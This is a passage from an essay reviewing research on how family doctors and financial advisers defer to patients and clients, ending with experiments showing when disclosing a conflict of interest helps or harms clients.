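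Practice closures are a better test of what a new doctor sees, because they make patients change doctors for reasons other than illness or dissatisfaction. In *Discontinuity in Care*, Simonsen, Skipper and colleagues (2019) followed 811,649 Danish adults whose family doctor's practice closed and compared them with 877,547 similar people whose practices closed three years later. Records passed automatically to the new doctor unless the patient objected, and patients saw a family doctor about as often as before.

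The new doctors started many treatments that the old ones had not. After a closure, the rate at which patients started taking a drug rose by about 48% for ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, 24% for statins, which lower cholesterol, and 31% for metformin, which treats diabetes. But the starting rates were low. In an ordinary quarter, only about three patients in 1,000 started an ACE inhibitor, and the paper estimates the total increase at 25 to 100 extra patients for every 10,000 who lost their doctor.

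Aarhus University's *Getting a new physician could be good for your health* credits the new doctor's "fresh eyes", arguing that the old doctor had come to see the patient as business as usual. But the new doctors were also younger on average, and might simply have prescribed more to everyone. Simonsen and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They estimated each practice's usual prescribing habits from data before the closures, worked out how much of the increase those habits would explain, and attributed the rest to the change of doctor. By this method, the change accounted for 93% of the increase for ACE inhibitors, 79% for statins and 64% for metformin.

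Those shares probably give too much credit to fresh eyes. "The rest" includes anything the estimate of habits missed, such as a previous doctor who slowed down in the last year or two of practice. When a practice closed for reasons other than retirement, the effect on new treatments was only about a third as large as after a retirement, though a new doctor should notice as much in either case. Giachello (2026) points out that there is little evidence on how family doctors change their practice as retirement approaches, and that evidence is needed to tell the two explanations apart.

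Other countries show some of the same pattern:

- In Germany, Monsees and Westphal (2025), in *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization and Some Implications for Health*, found that new diagnoses jumped in the first quarter after a doctor left and then commonly declined. Detection of heart failure rose by 46%. Diagnoses had dipped slightly before the departure, so part of the jump may be delayed work.
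- In the United States, Zhang (2022), in *The effects of physician retirement on patient outcomes*, found that detection of new chronic conditions rose by over 10% after a doctor retired. Costs also rose, by about $572 per patient over 18 months.
- In Sweden, Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees (2025), in *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague*, found no rise in cancer diagnoses or in treatment for chronic conditions among 21,737 patients whose main doctor left.

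The Swedish result may be the most useful of these. Swedish family doctors work in large group practices, and even patients with a main doctor regularly see that doctor's colleagues. In this study, about a quarter of visits were to someone else. Ellegård and colleagues suggest that this may be why a main doctor's departure mattered so little. A successor has less to discover about a patient if a colleague has already seen them.

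Finding more disease doesn't necessarily improve health, and a new prescription may be unnecessary. Simonsen and colleagues found more hospital care for heart disease, diabetes and cancer after practices closed. They attribute this to better detection, since a change of doctor could hardly cause cancer within months. That seems right for cancer, but some of the other admissions could reflect disrupted care. Use of emergency doctors also rose by 5% to 10%. Freget studied Danish practice closures during pregnancy and found that more babies were small for their gestational age. Patients may also go without a doctor if nobody assigns them a new one. In an American study summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, patients made 18% fewer primary care visits in the year after their doctor left.

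### Patients who ask for something

A doctor who overlooks a patient's high blood pressure has failed to pay attention, and there is no reason to think the patient wanted it overlooked. Doctors' deference to patients is easier to see when a patient asks for something. In *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) tested the effect of such requests using women trained to play patients. The 18 women made 298 unannounced visits to 152 American primary care doctors (I.M. Matters, 2010). They described either major depression or adjustment disorder, a temporary low mood brought on by circumstances. Some asked for Paxil, an antidepressant they said they had seen advertised on television, some asked more generally for medication, and some asked for nothing. The table shows how many received an antidepressant.

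| Condition described | No request | General request | Request for Paxil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 31% | 76% | 53% |
| Adjustment disorder | 10% | 39% | 55% |

The second row looks like deference, because asking for a brand raised prescribing more than fivefold even though the symptoms were the same and drugs were not clearly the right treatment. In the first row, though, the requests often led to treatment that a patient with major depression might well need. A doctor could also reason that a woman who asks for an antidepressant may feel worse than she is letting on, which would make her request weak evidence as well as pressure.

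Requests changed the diagnosis as well as the prescription. According to NIMH's *Actor patients requests for medications boost prescribing for depression*, doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis for 50% of the women with adjustment disorder who asked for medication, compared with 18% of those who didn't. The request may have made these doctors think harder about depression, or they may have decided to prescribe and then recorded a diagnosis to match. The trial doesn't show which. UCSF's *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (2006) describes a follow-up that found no sign that requests distracted doctors from taking a full history.

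The women in this trial were strangers to the doctors, so the trial measured the effect of a request but not of familiarity. A doctor who had known a patient for ten years might find it harder to refuse her, or might know that she had been through worse without drugs and tell her so.

Doctors may also give in because they fear an unhappy patient. I.M. Matters notes that more than 10% of visits involve a request for a drug, and that studies conflict on whether refusing one lowers satisfaction. Satisfaction scores are a poor guide to whether doctors give in, because a high score can come from trust the doctor has earned as well as from requests the doctor has granted. Sandvik and colleagues cite research in which satisfaction rose with the length of the relationship, sometimes over as much as five years.

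Family doctors in Norway decide whether a patient is too ill to work, and refusing a sick note can cost them income. They earn about €50 to €60 a year for each person on their list, plus fees for visits, and patients can change doctor twice a year. Using national records, Markussen and Røed (2017) found in *The market for paid sick leave* that doctors certified sick leave more leniently where they faced more competition for patients, and that a reputation for leniency attracted more patients. According to the IZA version of the paper, the family doctor is probably the person best placed to judge a patient's true condition, but is also a supplier whom the patient can leave.

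This evidence is about how much doctors depend on their patients, not how well they know them, and in Norway the doctors who know their patients best may depend on them least. Sandvik and colleagues found that patients in their first year with a doctor were on lists with an average of 70 vacant places, compared with 8.5 for patients who had stayed over 15 years. An established doctor with a nearly full list can more easily risk losing a patient by refusing a sick note than a new doctor who has a half-empty list and hardly knows anyone on it.

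### What doctors say about their own honesty

Surveys come closer to measuring candour, though they rely on doctors to report their own lapses. Iezzoni and colleagues (2012), in *Survey Shows That at Least Some Physicians Are Not Always Open or Honest with Patients*, analysed answers from 1,891 American doctors. Just over a tenth said they had told a patient something untrue in the previous year. Almost a fifth did not completely agree that doctors should never do this, and about a third did not completely agree that doctors should disclose serious medical errors to affected patients.

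The untruths reported in such a survey may not come from deference to patients, since a doctor may hide an error to protect himself or brighten a prognosis out of kindness. The questions also concerned doctors' practice in general, so the answers don't show whether doctors are less honest with patients they have known for years. To find out, researchers would need something like the hospice interviews, but with real conversations and with both new and long-standing patients.

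### Keeping the knowledge while limiting the deference

Shared records are the easiest safeguard, and the Nordic systems already have them. They give a second doctor the patient's history without the first doctor's attachment to the patient. But Simonsen and colleagues point out that a doctor's unwritten knowledge of a patient's preferences doesn't transfer easily. The records may also pass on the first doctor's mistakes, and a successor who reads "anxious, frequent complaints" at the top of a file may examine the next complaint less carefully.

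A periodic review by a colleague would go further. Every few years, another doctor in the practice could do the patient's routine check, including blood pressure, blood sugar and a review of medicines, before the patient returns to their usual doctor. The Danish closures suggest that this could find untreated disease, and unlike mandatory rotation, it wouldn't make anyone lose their doctor. The practice could also avoid switching doctors at a bad time, such as late in pregnancy. However, none of these studies tested a planned review, and the Swedish results suggest that it would add little where patients already see several doctors. It would help most where a doctor works alone, as in 78% of the Danish practices that closed.

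Neither measure does much about sick notes, where the problem is the doctor's stake in keeping the patient. For benefits, an insurer or public agency could give the decision to an independent medical assessor, who would gain nothing from the patient's loyalty. But the assessor would know much less about the patient, and could have a conflict of interest if paid by the body that pays the benefit. A sensible compromise would be for the family doctor to supply the history and examination findings and for the assessor to decide whether they meet the standard. The family doctor could still slant the findings, but would no longer have to refuse the patient.

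## Financial advisers and what they do with clients' profiles

Financial advisers have to ask at the outset for the kind of facts that a family doctor learns over years of appointments. In most rich countries, an adviser who recommends investments must first find out the client's goals, means and tolerance for risk, which make up the client's profile. Researchers have compared firms' records of clients' profiles and portfolios and found a surprisingly weak link between them.

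### What advisers must ask and how they earn their money

An investment that suits one client can ruin another. A 30-year-old with a steady salary can wait for share prices to recover after a crash, but a 64-year-old who needs the money next year can't. A client's goals determine when they will need the money, their means determine how much they can afford to lose, and their risk tolerance is how large a fall they could bear without panicking and selling.

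From January 2010, German law also required written minutes of every advisory meeting. *Client Involvement in Expert Advice* (Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues, 2018) explains that the minutes had to cover the client's situation and needs, the products discussed, and the adviser's final recommendation with the reasons for it. The adviser had to sign them and normally give the client a copy before carrying out a trade.

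Rules about how to use a profile can be much looser. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (ideas42, 2018) describes American brokers' duty to give "suitable" advice as a vague guideline. Many portfolios could count as suitable for the same client, so a broker was free to choose the one that paid the broker most.

Advisers commonly earn commissions or percentage fees. With a commission, the company that runs a fund pays the adviser when a client buys it, and often for as long as the client keeps it. With a percentage fee, the adviser takes a share of the client's investments each year, so a 1% fee on $200,000 brings in $2,000. Commissions give advisers a reason to recommend costly funds and frequent trades. A percentage fee gives them less reason to do that, but it gives them a reason to keep quiet if the client would do better to withdraw the money and pay off a mortgage.

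Clients may not notice either charge. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in a draft of *Retail Financial Advice*, note that clients rarely pay advisers directly; the money comes out of the funds instead. At the German bank that Hackethal and colleagues studied, advisers earned a fixed wage plus a variable part of at most 10% of their salary. The variable part typically depended on team or branch results, new money from clients, and client satisfaction surveys, so advisers had a small stake in pleasing clients but little direct stake in any one product.

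### First meetings with mystery shoppers

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained testers to pose as clients and see how advisers responded to their mistakes. Some testers showed the adviser a portfolio that chased returns by buying whatever had recently done well. Others showed a large holding of stock in a single company, or a diversified set of index funds, which track a whole market at low cost.

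The design is clever because good advice, the adviser's financial interest and deference to the client point in different directions for different portfolios:

| Portfolio the tester showed | Good advice | Advice that pays the adviser | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chases recent returns | Stop chasing | Keep chasing | Keep chasing |
| Mostly one company's stock | Diversify | Move into funds that pay the adviser | Keep the stock |
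| Diversified, low-fee index funds | Keep them | Move into costlier funds | Keep them |

Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the ones that made the advisers money. Advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, in which a manager picks investments for a higher fee, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

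The index-fund portfolio reveals the most about advisers' motives, because an adviser who wanted only to please the client, or only to give good advice, would have left it alone. Encouraging returns-chasing is harder to interpret, since it both pleases the client and earns the adviser money. Even advice to sell the company stock wouldn't prove much about an adviser's honesty, because the right advice in that case is also profitable for the adviser.

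A field experiment in India by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, described by Hackethal and colleagues, comes closer to isolating deference. It tested life insurance agents who worked on commission. The agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs about which product suited them, even when the more suitable product would have earned the agents more. They may have feared losing the sale if they objected.

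Like the women in the antidepressant trial, the mystery shoppers were strangers to the professionals they visited, so the study measured conflicts of interest and deference only among advisers who didn't know their clients. Hackethal and colleagues, citing the mystery-shopper study, raise the possibility that advisers indulge clients early on to win them and steer them towards high-fee products later. The visits also recorded only what advisers said, and some advisers may have believed their own advice.

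ideas42, which worked with the three researchers, says that conflicts of interest in the industry cost Americans $17 billion a year and reduce individual returns by an average of one percentage point. It attributes these estimates to other academic research, so they shouldn't be cited as results of the visits.

### How much of a portfolio the profile explains

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) uses records from four Canadian financial institutions on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. The records include each client's risk tolerance, age, income, occupation, financial knowledge and investment horizon (how long until they would need the money). The paper measures how well these facts predict the share of a client's portfolio in equities, which are riskier than bonds or cash.

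On average, the clients with the least tolerance for risk had 40% of their portfolio in risky assets, and those with the most had 80%. Clients under 40 also held a larger share in risky assets than those close to retirement. But clients with similar profiles often had very different portfolios. Together, the recorded traits explained only 12% of the variation in portfolio risk. Adding the identity of the adviser raised the figure to 30%.

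The adviser mattered even more for the share of equity money invested in Canadian companies. Client traits explained 4% of the variation in that share, and the adviser's identity explained another 24%. An adviser at the 75th percentile for risk put 20 percentage points more of a client's portfolio into equities than one at the 25th, which is half the gap in equity share between the most cautious clients and the boldest.

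Clients may choose advisers who think as they do, so Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from the mix that the old adviser's clients usually held and towards the mix the new adviser favoured.

An adviser might also know important things about a client that no form records. The 2014 draft partly addresses this by looking at clients who changed advisers and allowing for everything about each client that stayed the same, recorded or not. Those fixed differences between clients explained 30% of the variation in risk, and adding the adviser raised this to 45%. So even if advisers act on lasting traits that no form records, their own habits could still explain a good deal of the variation.

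Many advisers seem to have a favourite portfolio and give something close to it to every client. If they mostly gave clients what they wanted, an adviser's portfolios should vary as much as the clients' wishes do. According to the draft, the best predictor of how much risk a client took was how much risk the adviser took with their own money.

Advised portfolios cost clients 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than life-cycle funds. These funds automatically shift from equities to safer assets as the investor approaches retirement, so they tailor the portfolio to little more than the investor's age.

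An adviser can also use facts about a client to the client's disadvantage. In *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2021) studied minutes from about 27,000 real advisory meetings. They found that advisers recommended more expensive funds to women than to men, after allowing for the funds' risk, and that women received rebates less often. The advice varied with the client's gender, but women do not benefit from paying more for the same level of risk. Advice that varies from client to client is therefore not necessarily better informed.

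### Advisers who make the same mistakes with their own money

The mystery-shopper results could mean that advisers knowingly mislead their clients for money. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tested this explanation by examining how Canadian advisers invested their own savings. If advisers knew that cheap index funds were better, they should have bought them for themselves.

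Advisers typically invested their own money just as they told their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their net returns of −3% a year were similar to their clients'. They kept these habits after leaving the industry, which suggests they weren't holding bad funds just to make their sales pitch more convincing.

As with the café owner's accountant, a client can't tell from the advice alone whether it is dishonest or sincerely mistaken. Suppose two advisers recommend the same fund, which charges 2.5% a year. The first privately thinks it a poor choice and keeps his own savings in an index fund. The second keeps her retirement savings in the fund she recommends. Asking them what they own would expose the first adviser, but it would make the second's advice seem even more trustworthy.

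The findings don't rule out harm from conflicts of interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. It also found that most of the differences in advisers' pay came from differences in their beliefs. But commissions may help create those beliefs. A firm that depends on commissions has reason to hire people who believe in active funds and to train its other advisers to believe in them, and someone who has sold such funds for 20 years may not want to conclude that they were a bad idea. We can therefore infer from an adviser's sincerity that the advice matches the adviser's beliefs, but not how the adviser came to hold them.

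### How trust can lead to higher fees and flattery

*Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) suggests that people keep paying advisers despite their poor performance partly because they are buying peace of mind. Many people are too anxious to invest in equities on their own and will do it only with someone they trust, much as they might accept a treatment from their own doctor that they would refuse from a stranger. The model shows how this trust lets an investment manager charge more, and why the manager might then go along with a client's mistakes.

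It starts with a client deciding what share of her wealth, *x*, to put into a risky fund. She expects the fund to earn *R* more than cash, and the manager charges a fee of *f*. The fund's risk is *σ*, the variance of its returns, and *a* measures how anxious she feels about taking risk with this manager. Her satisfaction, beyond what cash would give her, is

*x*(*R* − *f*) − ½*aσx*²

The first part is her expected gain after fees and the second is the discomfort of bearing risk. Her satisfaction is highest when

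*x* = (*R* − *f*) / (*aσ*)

Trust lowers *a*. If she is half as anxious with a manager she trusts, she invests twice as much.

Next, suppose a rival offers the same fund. She trusts the rival less, so her anxiety there is *a*/*τ*, where *τ* is a number between 0 and 1. Working out her satisfaction with each manager shows that she stays where she is as long as

(*R* − *f*)² ≥ *τ*(*R* − *f*′)²

where *f*′ is the rival's fee. If *R* is 6%, *τ* is 0.64 and the rival works for free, she will still pay her own manager up to 1.2% a year. She isn't being fooled about the fund's return. She simply dislikes taking the risk with anyone else.

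Gennaioli and colleagues then let two managers compete. Half the clients prefer each one, and *τ* varies evenly among them from 1 − *θ* to 1, so that a larger *θ* means stronger personal loyalties. Both managers end up charging

*f* = [*θ* / (1 + *θ*)] × *R*/2

When *θ* is zero, clients see the managers as interchangeable, and competition pushes the fee down to the managers' costs, which the model sets at zero. When *θ* is 1, managers take a quarter of the expected return, or 1.5% if *R* is 6%.

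So far, clients have had accurate expectations. When they don't, both the fee and the amount they invest depend on the return they *expect*, so the manager's profit from a fund rises with the square of the expected return. Imagine two equally risky funds, one fashionable and one dull, that will each earn 5% above cash. A client who knows this gives the manager a profit proportional to 25 + 25, or 50. If she instead expects the fashionable fund to earn 8% above cash and the dull one 2%, the profit is proportional to 64 + 4, or 68. Her expectations are right on average, but the manager earns 36% more from her than if she knew the truth.

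Concern for reputation could discourage managers from indulging clients' mistakes, since a manager who avoids an overpriced fund will look clever later. To include this, the model adds a second period in which clients judge managers on their results. If clients trust both managers equally, the two can't both end up indulging clients' mistakes, because competition has already removed the profit from doing so. If clients are so loyal that they never leave, managers indulge them when future profits matter little enough to the managers, or when returns reveal too little about skill. Gennaioli and colleagues couldn't solve the full model for the cases in between, which are presumably the most common.

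A laboratory experiment gives some support to the first part of the model. In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos had participants play a game that showed how trustworthy each money manager was, and then let them invest. Participants took substantially more risk with a more trustworthy manager, even one who charged more. The experiment tested what clients do with trust, but not whether managers exploit mistaken beliefs.

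The Canadian records fit the idea that advisers give clients the confidence to take risks. Foerster and colleagues estimated in their draft that having an adviser raised the share of a household's money in risky assets by 30 percentage points. If equities earn 6% a year more than safe assets, that increase adds 1.8% a year to the household's return. But clients paid 1.7% more than they would have for a life-cycle fund, so fees took nearly all the gain. Clients may still have benefited from help with tax or retirement planning, or from feeling less anxious.

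The model fits less well with the finding that advisers make the same mistakes as their clients. Gennaioli and colleagues assume that managers know which fund is overpriced and indulge clients anyway. Some advisers probably do this, but others probably love the fashionable fund too and don't need a financial reason to recommend it.

Gennaioli and colleagues also treat each client's trust as fixed, although they list familiarity and personal relationships among its sources, along with advertising and "schmoozing". If trust grows over the years, their model implies that long-standing clients would be easier to overcharge and more profitable to flatter, but this prediction still needs testing.

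### What happened when clients brought their own ideas

German law required minutes of advice meetings, and these give a rare view of what happened in them. Hackethal and colleagues analysed the minutes of 16,933 meetings between 6,204 clients and 429 advisers at one large bank from 2010 to 2013. The bank told its advisers to recommend funds from a standard list, though they could discuss something else if the client brought it up. The listed funds were expensive but well diversified, and the bank's own mixed funds cost an average of 2.28% a year.

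About 8% of clients asked for a particular investment at least once. One wanted to put €18,000 into a Jamaican bond, and another wanted an investment because his son owned it. About 59% of all recommendations came from the standard list, but advisers were 12 percentage points less likely to recommend a standard product to these clients than to others. The gap was still about 7 points after the researchers accounted for the client's characteristics, existing portfolio and adviser.

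Clients with ideas ended up with more single stocks and more German shares. Their returns after fees were not significantly different from other clients', but their portfolios were more volatile. Their Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe interest rate by the volatility, was lower by about 0.06, where the average was 0.45. They were as satisfied with the bank as other clients.

Hackethal and colleagues reasonably conclude that advisers pandered to these clients, but the minutes can't quite prove it. A client is entitled to buy a Jamaican bond, and the adviser might have argued against it before giving in. The researchers treat each recorded recommendation as a consensus between adviser and client, so it doesn't show what the adviser alone would have recommended. Advisers also wrote the minutes themselves, and one who expected a product to do badly had good reason to note that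 it was the client's idea.

The same study has the only direct evidence I found on how the length of the adviser's relationship with a client affects investment advice, and that evidence is weak. Clients had been with the bank for an average of 20 years, but at the time of a meeting they had known their adviser for only 2.6 years. With each additional year of that relationship, the adviser was about 0.7 percentage points less likely to recommend a standard product. The margin of error just reaches zero. Even if the effect is real, it could mean that advisers learned to tailor their advice, became more deferential, or both.

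Changes of adviser, which mostly happened because the old one left the branch or resigned, provide similar evidence. A new adviser was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend a standard product. But in the main analysis, standard products were about 10 points less likely at a first meeting, which doesn't fit a simple story of advisers recommending fewer of them as they get to know a client. There was also no clear evidence that advisers deferred more, or less, to clients with their own ideas just after a change. The estimated difference was 3 points, with a margin of error of about 7 either way.

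Long-standing customers of the bank paid slightly less. An extra ten years with the bank was associated with annual transaction costs about 0.04 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 0.6. This could reflect loyalty discounts or clients who trade less as easily as better advice. The figure also measures time with the bank, and a long-standing customer may have had a new adviser.

### Changing how advisers earn and what they owe

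Britain, the Netherlands and Australia have banned commissions on much of the investment advice that ordinary people receive. A ban gives advisers less reason to favour funds that pay them, which was the main problem in the mystery-shopper visits. It has less effect on advisers who sincerely prefer expensive funds, at least until firms change whom they hire and how they train their advisers.

A ban may not reduce deference either. Hackethal and colleagues suggest that advisers on a fixed fee may be more likely to go along with harmful requests. Such an adviser earns nothing extra from any particular product but still loses the fee if the client leaves. The German bank partly illustrates this, since its advisers earned mostly fixed wages and still departed from the standard list when clients asked. Meyer, Uhr and Loos (2023) also warn that fee-only advice isn't necessarily better for clients,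 although policymakers assume it is.

Stricter rules can also leave fewer people with an adviser. In 2001, Canada began requiring firms that sold mutual funds to register with a supervisory body, hold minimum capital and submit to audits. Their advisers had to have training and meet a basic standard of conduct. Quebec was exempt, so Foerster and colleagues could compare it with the other provinces. In their draft, they estimate that the rules made households roughly 10% less likely to use an adviser. Before the change, 43% had used one. A commission ban, which these rules did not include, could have a similar effect if clients refuse to pay a visible bill for advice that used to seem free. Based on the draft's figures for fees and returns, the households that went without an adviser may not have lost much money.

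A fiduciary duty legally requires advisers to put the client's interest ahead of their own, but it doesn't dictate how they are paid. It should help most against advisers who knowingly recommend a worse product. An adviser who owns the fund she recommends can honestly say that she acted in the client's interest, unless the duty also requires her to compare its cost with that of cheaper funds. Any test of such a duty needs to separate improvements in advice from changes in which firms stay in the market, and to count the clients who no longer get advice. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi examine the duty in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*.

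The German minutes could be adapted into a cheaper safeguard against deference. Before the meeting, the adviser could write down what they would recommend from the profile alone, including the total annual cost and the nearest low-cost alternative. If the client then asked for something else, the minutes would show both the original and final recommendations and the reason for the change. The client could still buy the Jamaican bond, but would know what the adviser had recommended before the client mentioned it. A supervisor could also check whether one adviser's original recommendations were nearly the same for everyone, or whether advisers offered women costlier funds than men with the same profile.

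## Disclosing conflicts and seeking second opinions

A commission ban removes a conflict of interest. More often, regulators leave the conflict in place and require advisers to disclose it, so that clients can take it into account or ask another adviser for a second opinion. In some experiments, disclosure and second opinions each led the original adviser to give worse advice.

### Advice about a jar of coins

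Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and each acted as either an adviser or a client throughout. There were six rounds, with a different jar in each:

1. The advisers examined the jar closely. They also knew that it held between $10 and $30, which the clients did not.
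2. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value.
3. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions and gave one to each client, so nobody knew who was advising whom.
4. The clients saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then wrote down their own estimates.

A client earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, and 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error. Some advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted their clients to be accurate. The others had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the client's estimate was above the true value, up to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Only about half of these advisers' clients saw a note about the conflict, in large bold type directly under the suggestion.

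Advisers also wrote down their best estimate of each jar's value, and could earn up to $2 for accuracy. Like the hospice interviews, these estimates separate what advisers believed from what they told clients. The table gives the averages. The jars' actual average value was $18.16.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
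| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the conflict made almost no difference to what advisers believed, but it raised their suggestions by $4. Clients became more sceptical, and the gap between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by about $2.50, although this increase was not statistically significant. Disclosure protects clients only if they take off at least as much as the adviser adds, and these clients took off less.

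Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate more as a strategy, to make up for the discounting they expect from clients. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Both could easily be at work, and the coin experiment can't separate them.

Clients who knew about the conflict gave estimates that averaged $18.14, almost exactly the true average, but their individual estimates were further off than anyone else's. Their estimates varied more, and errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the average. Most people also underestimated the jars' value, so exaggerated advice sometimes happened to push clients closer to the truth. That is probably why a hidden conflict cost clients only five cents a round compared with honest advice.

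To allow for this, Cain recalculated the earnings using the private estimates of the advisers who were paid for accuracy as the jars' values. On this basis, clients earned $2.42 with honest advice, $1.89 with a hidden conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one. With the jars' real values, the loss from disclosure fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the increase in clients' errors was clearer (p < 0.01).

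A follow-up used a more familiar task, estimating the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for all four rounds, and advisers had to write the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. The pattern held in every round, including the last two, when participants had learned the price of the previous house. Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

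Clients may also be unable to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students saw suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low, then answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States. Some students were warned that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. The suggested numbers strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

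### Less trust but more pressure

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make it harder for clients to reject advice they can see is bad. They recruited members of the public and paired each adviser with a client who was a stranger. The client could see all the prizes in two draws, A and B, before choosing one and rolling a die to find out which prize they had won. Draw A was better, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it.

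In the main comparison, the adviser got a draw of their own only if the client chose die B. The adviser recommended a draw in writing, then watched the client choose. Some advisers had to add a disclosure that ended "so it is in my interest that you choose die B."

Disclosure raised the share of clients who chose the worse draw from 42% to 76%, even though clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less. Among those whose adviser had recommended B, agreement that the adviser had put the client's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. But discomfort about turning down the advice rose from 2.57 to 3.14, and clients felt more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, because once both people know what the adviser wants, saying no feels like refusing a request to someone's face.

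The effect persisted with larger prizes. When the top prize was a $50 voucher, disclosure raised the share of people choosing the worse draw from 30% to 75%. It also raised the share from 55% to 82% in an experiment where only the adviser knew what one of the prizes was, which is closer to asking an expert.

Several changes reduced the pressure:

- **The client heard about the conflict from the researchers.** In one experiment, 53% of these clients chose the worse draw, compared with 75% of those who heard about it from the adviser.
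- **The adviser didn't know that the client knew.** In another experiment, 77% chose the worse draw when the adviser disclosed the conflict. This fell to 60% when the researchers disclosed it and the adviser knew they had, and to 43% when the adviser didn't know.
- **The client could reconsider after the adviser left.** At first, 71% chose the worse draw, but only 41% kept to that choice.
- **The client chose in private from the start.** Here 42% chose the worse draw after disclosure, still far more than the 12% who did so without it.

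As the last comparison shows, privacy helped a lot but did not make disclosure harmless.

Clients may have chosen B simply out of kindness, since it gave the adviser a prize. Sah and colleagues doubt this, partly because clients in their first experiment were less pleased with their choice when the adviser had disclosed the conflict, though the later experiments didn't show this difference. Stronger evidence against kindness is that many clients changed their minds once the adviser had left, even though the adviser would still lose the reward if they switched.

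These experiments also give less support to the idea that disclosure worsens the advice. Advisers were not significantly more likely to recommend the worse draw when they had to disclose their interest. In the experiment on private choices, 64% recommended it with disclosure, compared with 76% without. But most advisers recommended the worse draw anyway, and a choice between two draws leaves less room for exaggeration than a dollar estimate.

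The participants were strangers, so these results don't directly show what happens after years of acquaintance. Sah and colleagues expect the pressure to be stronger in a continuing relationship. That seems likely for someone like the café owner, who would have to see her accountant again after refusing the loan that earns him a commission. A long-standing client might also take the disclosure less seriously. Sah and colleagues cite a survey in which many patients accepted that conflicts might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being influenced.

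### When disclosure has helped

The researchers who ran the coin experiment present it as a challenge to the belief that disclosure is a reliable remedy. People sometimes cite it as proof that disclosure backfires, but in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, the researchers write of the harm to clients, "We do not believe that this is a general result".

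Later experiments support that caution. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) repeated and extended the coin study. Disclosure seemed useful when advisers knew only a little more than clients, but harmful when they knew much more. This makes sense because a client who knows almost nothing about the question has little else to base a decision on after rejecting the advice. Disclosure could also hurt clients whose adviser had a conflict but gave good advice anyway, because those clients discounted advice they should have followed.

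An experiment on financial advice found no sign that disclosing a conflict of interest made advisers exaggerate more. The conflict itself harmed clients, but disclosing it harmed advisers instead.

Penalties and reputation can help too. Sah and colleagues cite Church and Kuang, who found that disclosure reduced bias when sanctions were available, and Koch and Schmidt, who found that it also did so when the same two people dealt with each other repeatedly and reputation mattered. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

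Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of the positive results wouldn't carry over to real life, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor owns shares in a clinic can't be sure of that. The doctor may sincerely believe that the clinic is the best place to go, as many Canadian financial advisers believed in the funds they sold. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the original coin experiment, because its advisers almost certainly noticed that they were exaggerating, whereas a doctor who doesn't feel dishonest has no guilt for disclosure to relieve.

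Real disclosure laws also have a mixed record. Sah and colleagues cite research suggesting that such laws are unlikely to change doctors' prescribing much. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But prescriptions of generic drugs fell too, so it isn't obvious that patients received better advice.

Disclosure may do the most good before the adviser meets the client. An adviser who must disclose a commission may turn it down to be able to say truthfully that there is nothing to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein cite their earlier research in support of this in *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (2015). The effect requires that the adviser be free to refuse the conflict and that clients would go elsewhere if the adviser kept it.

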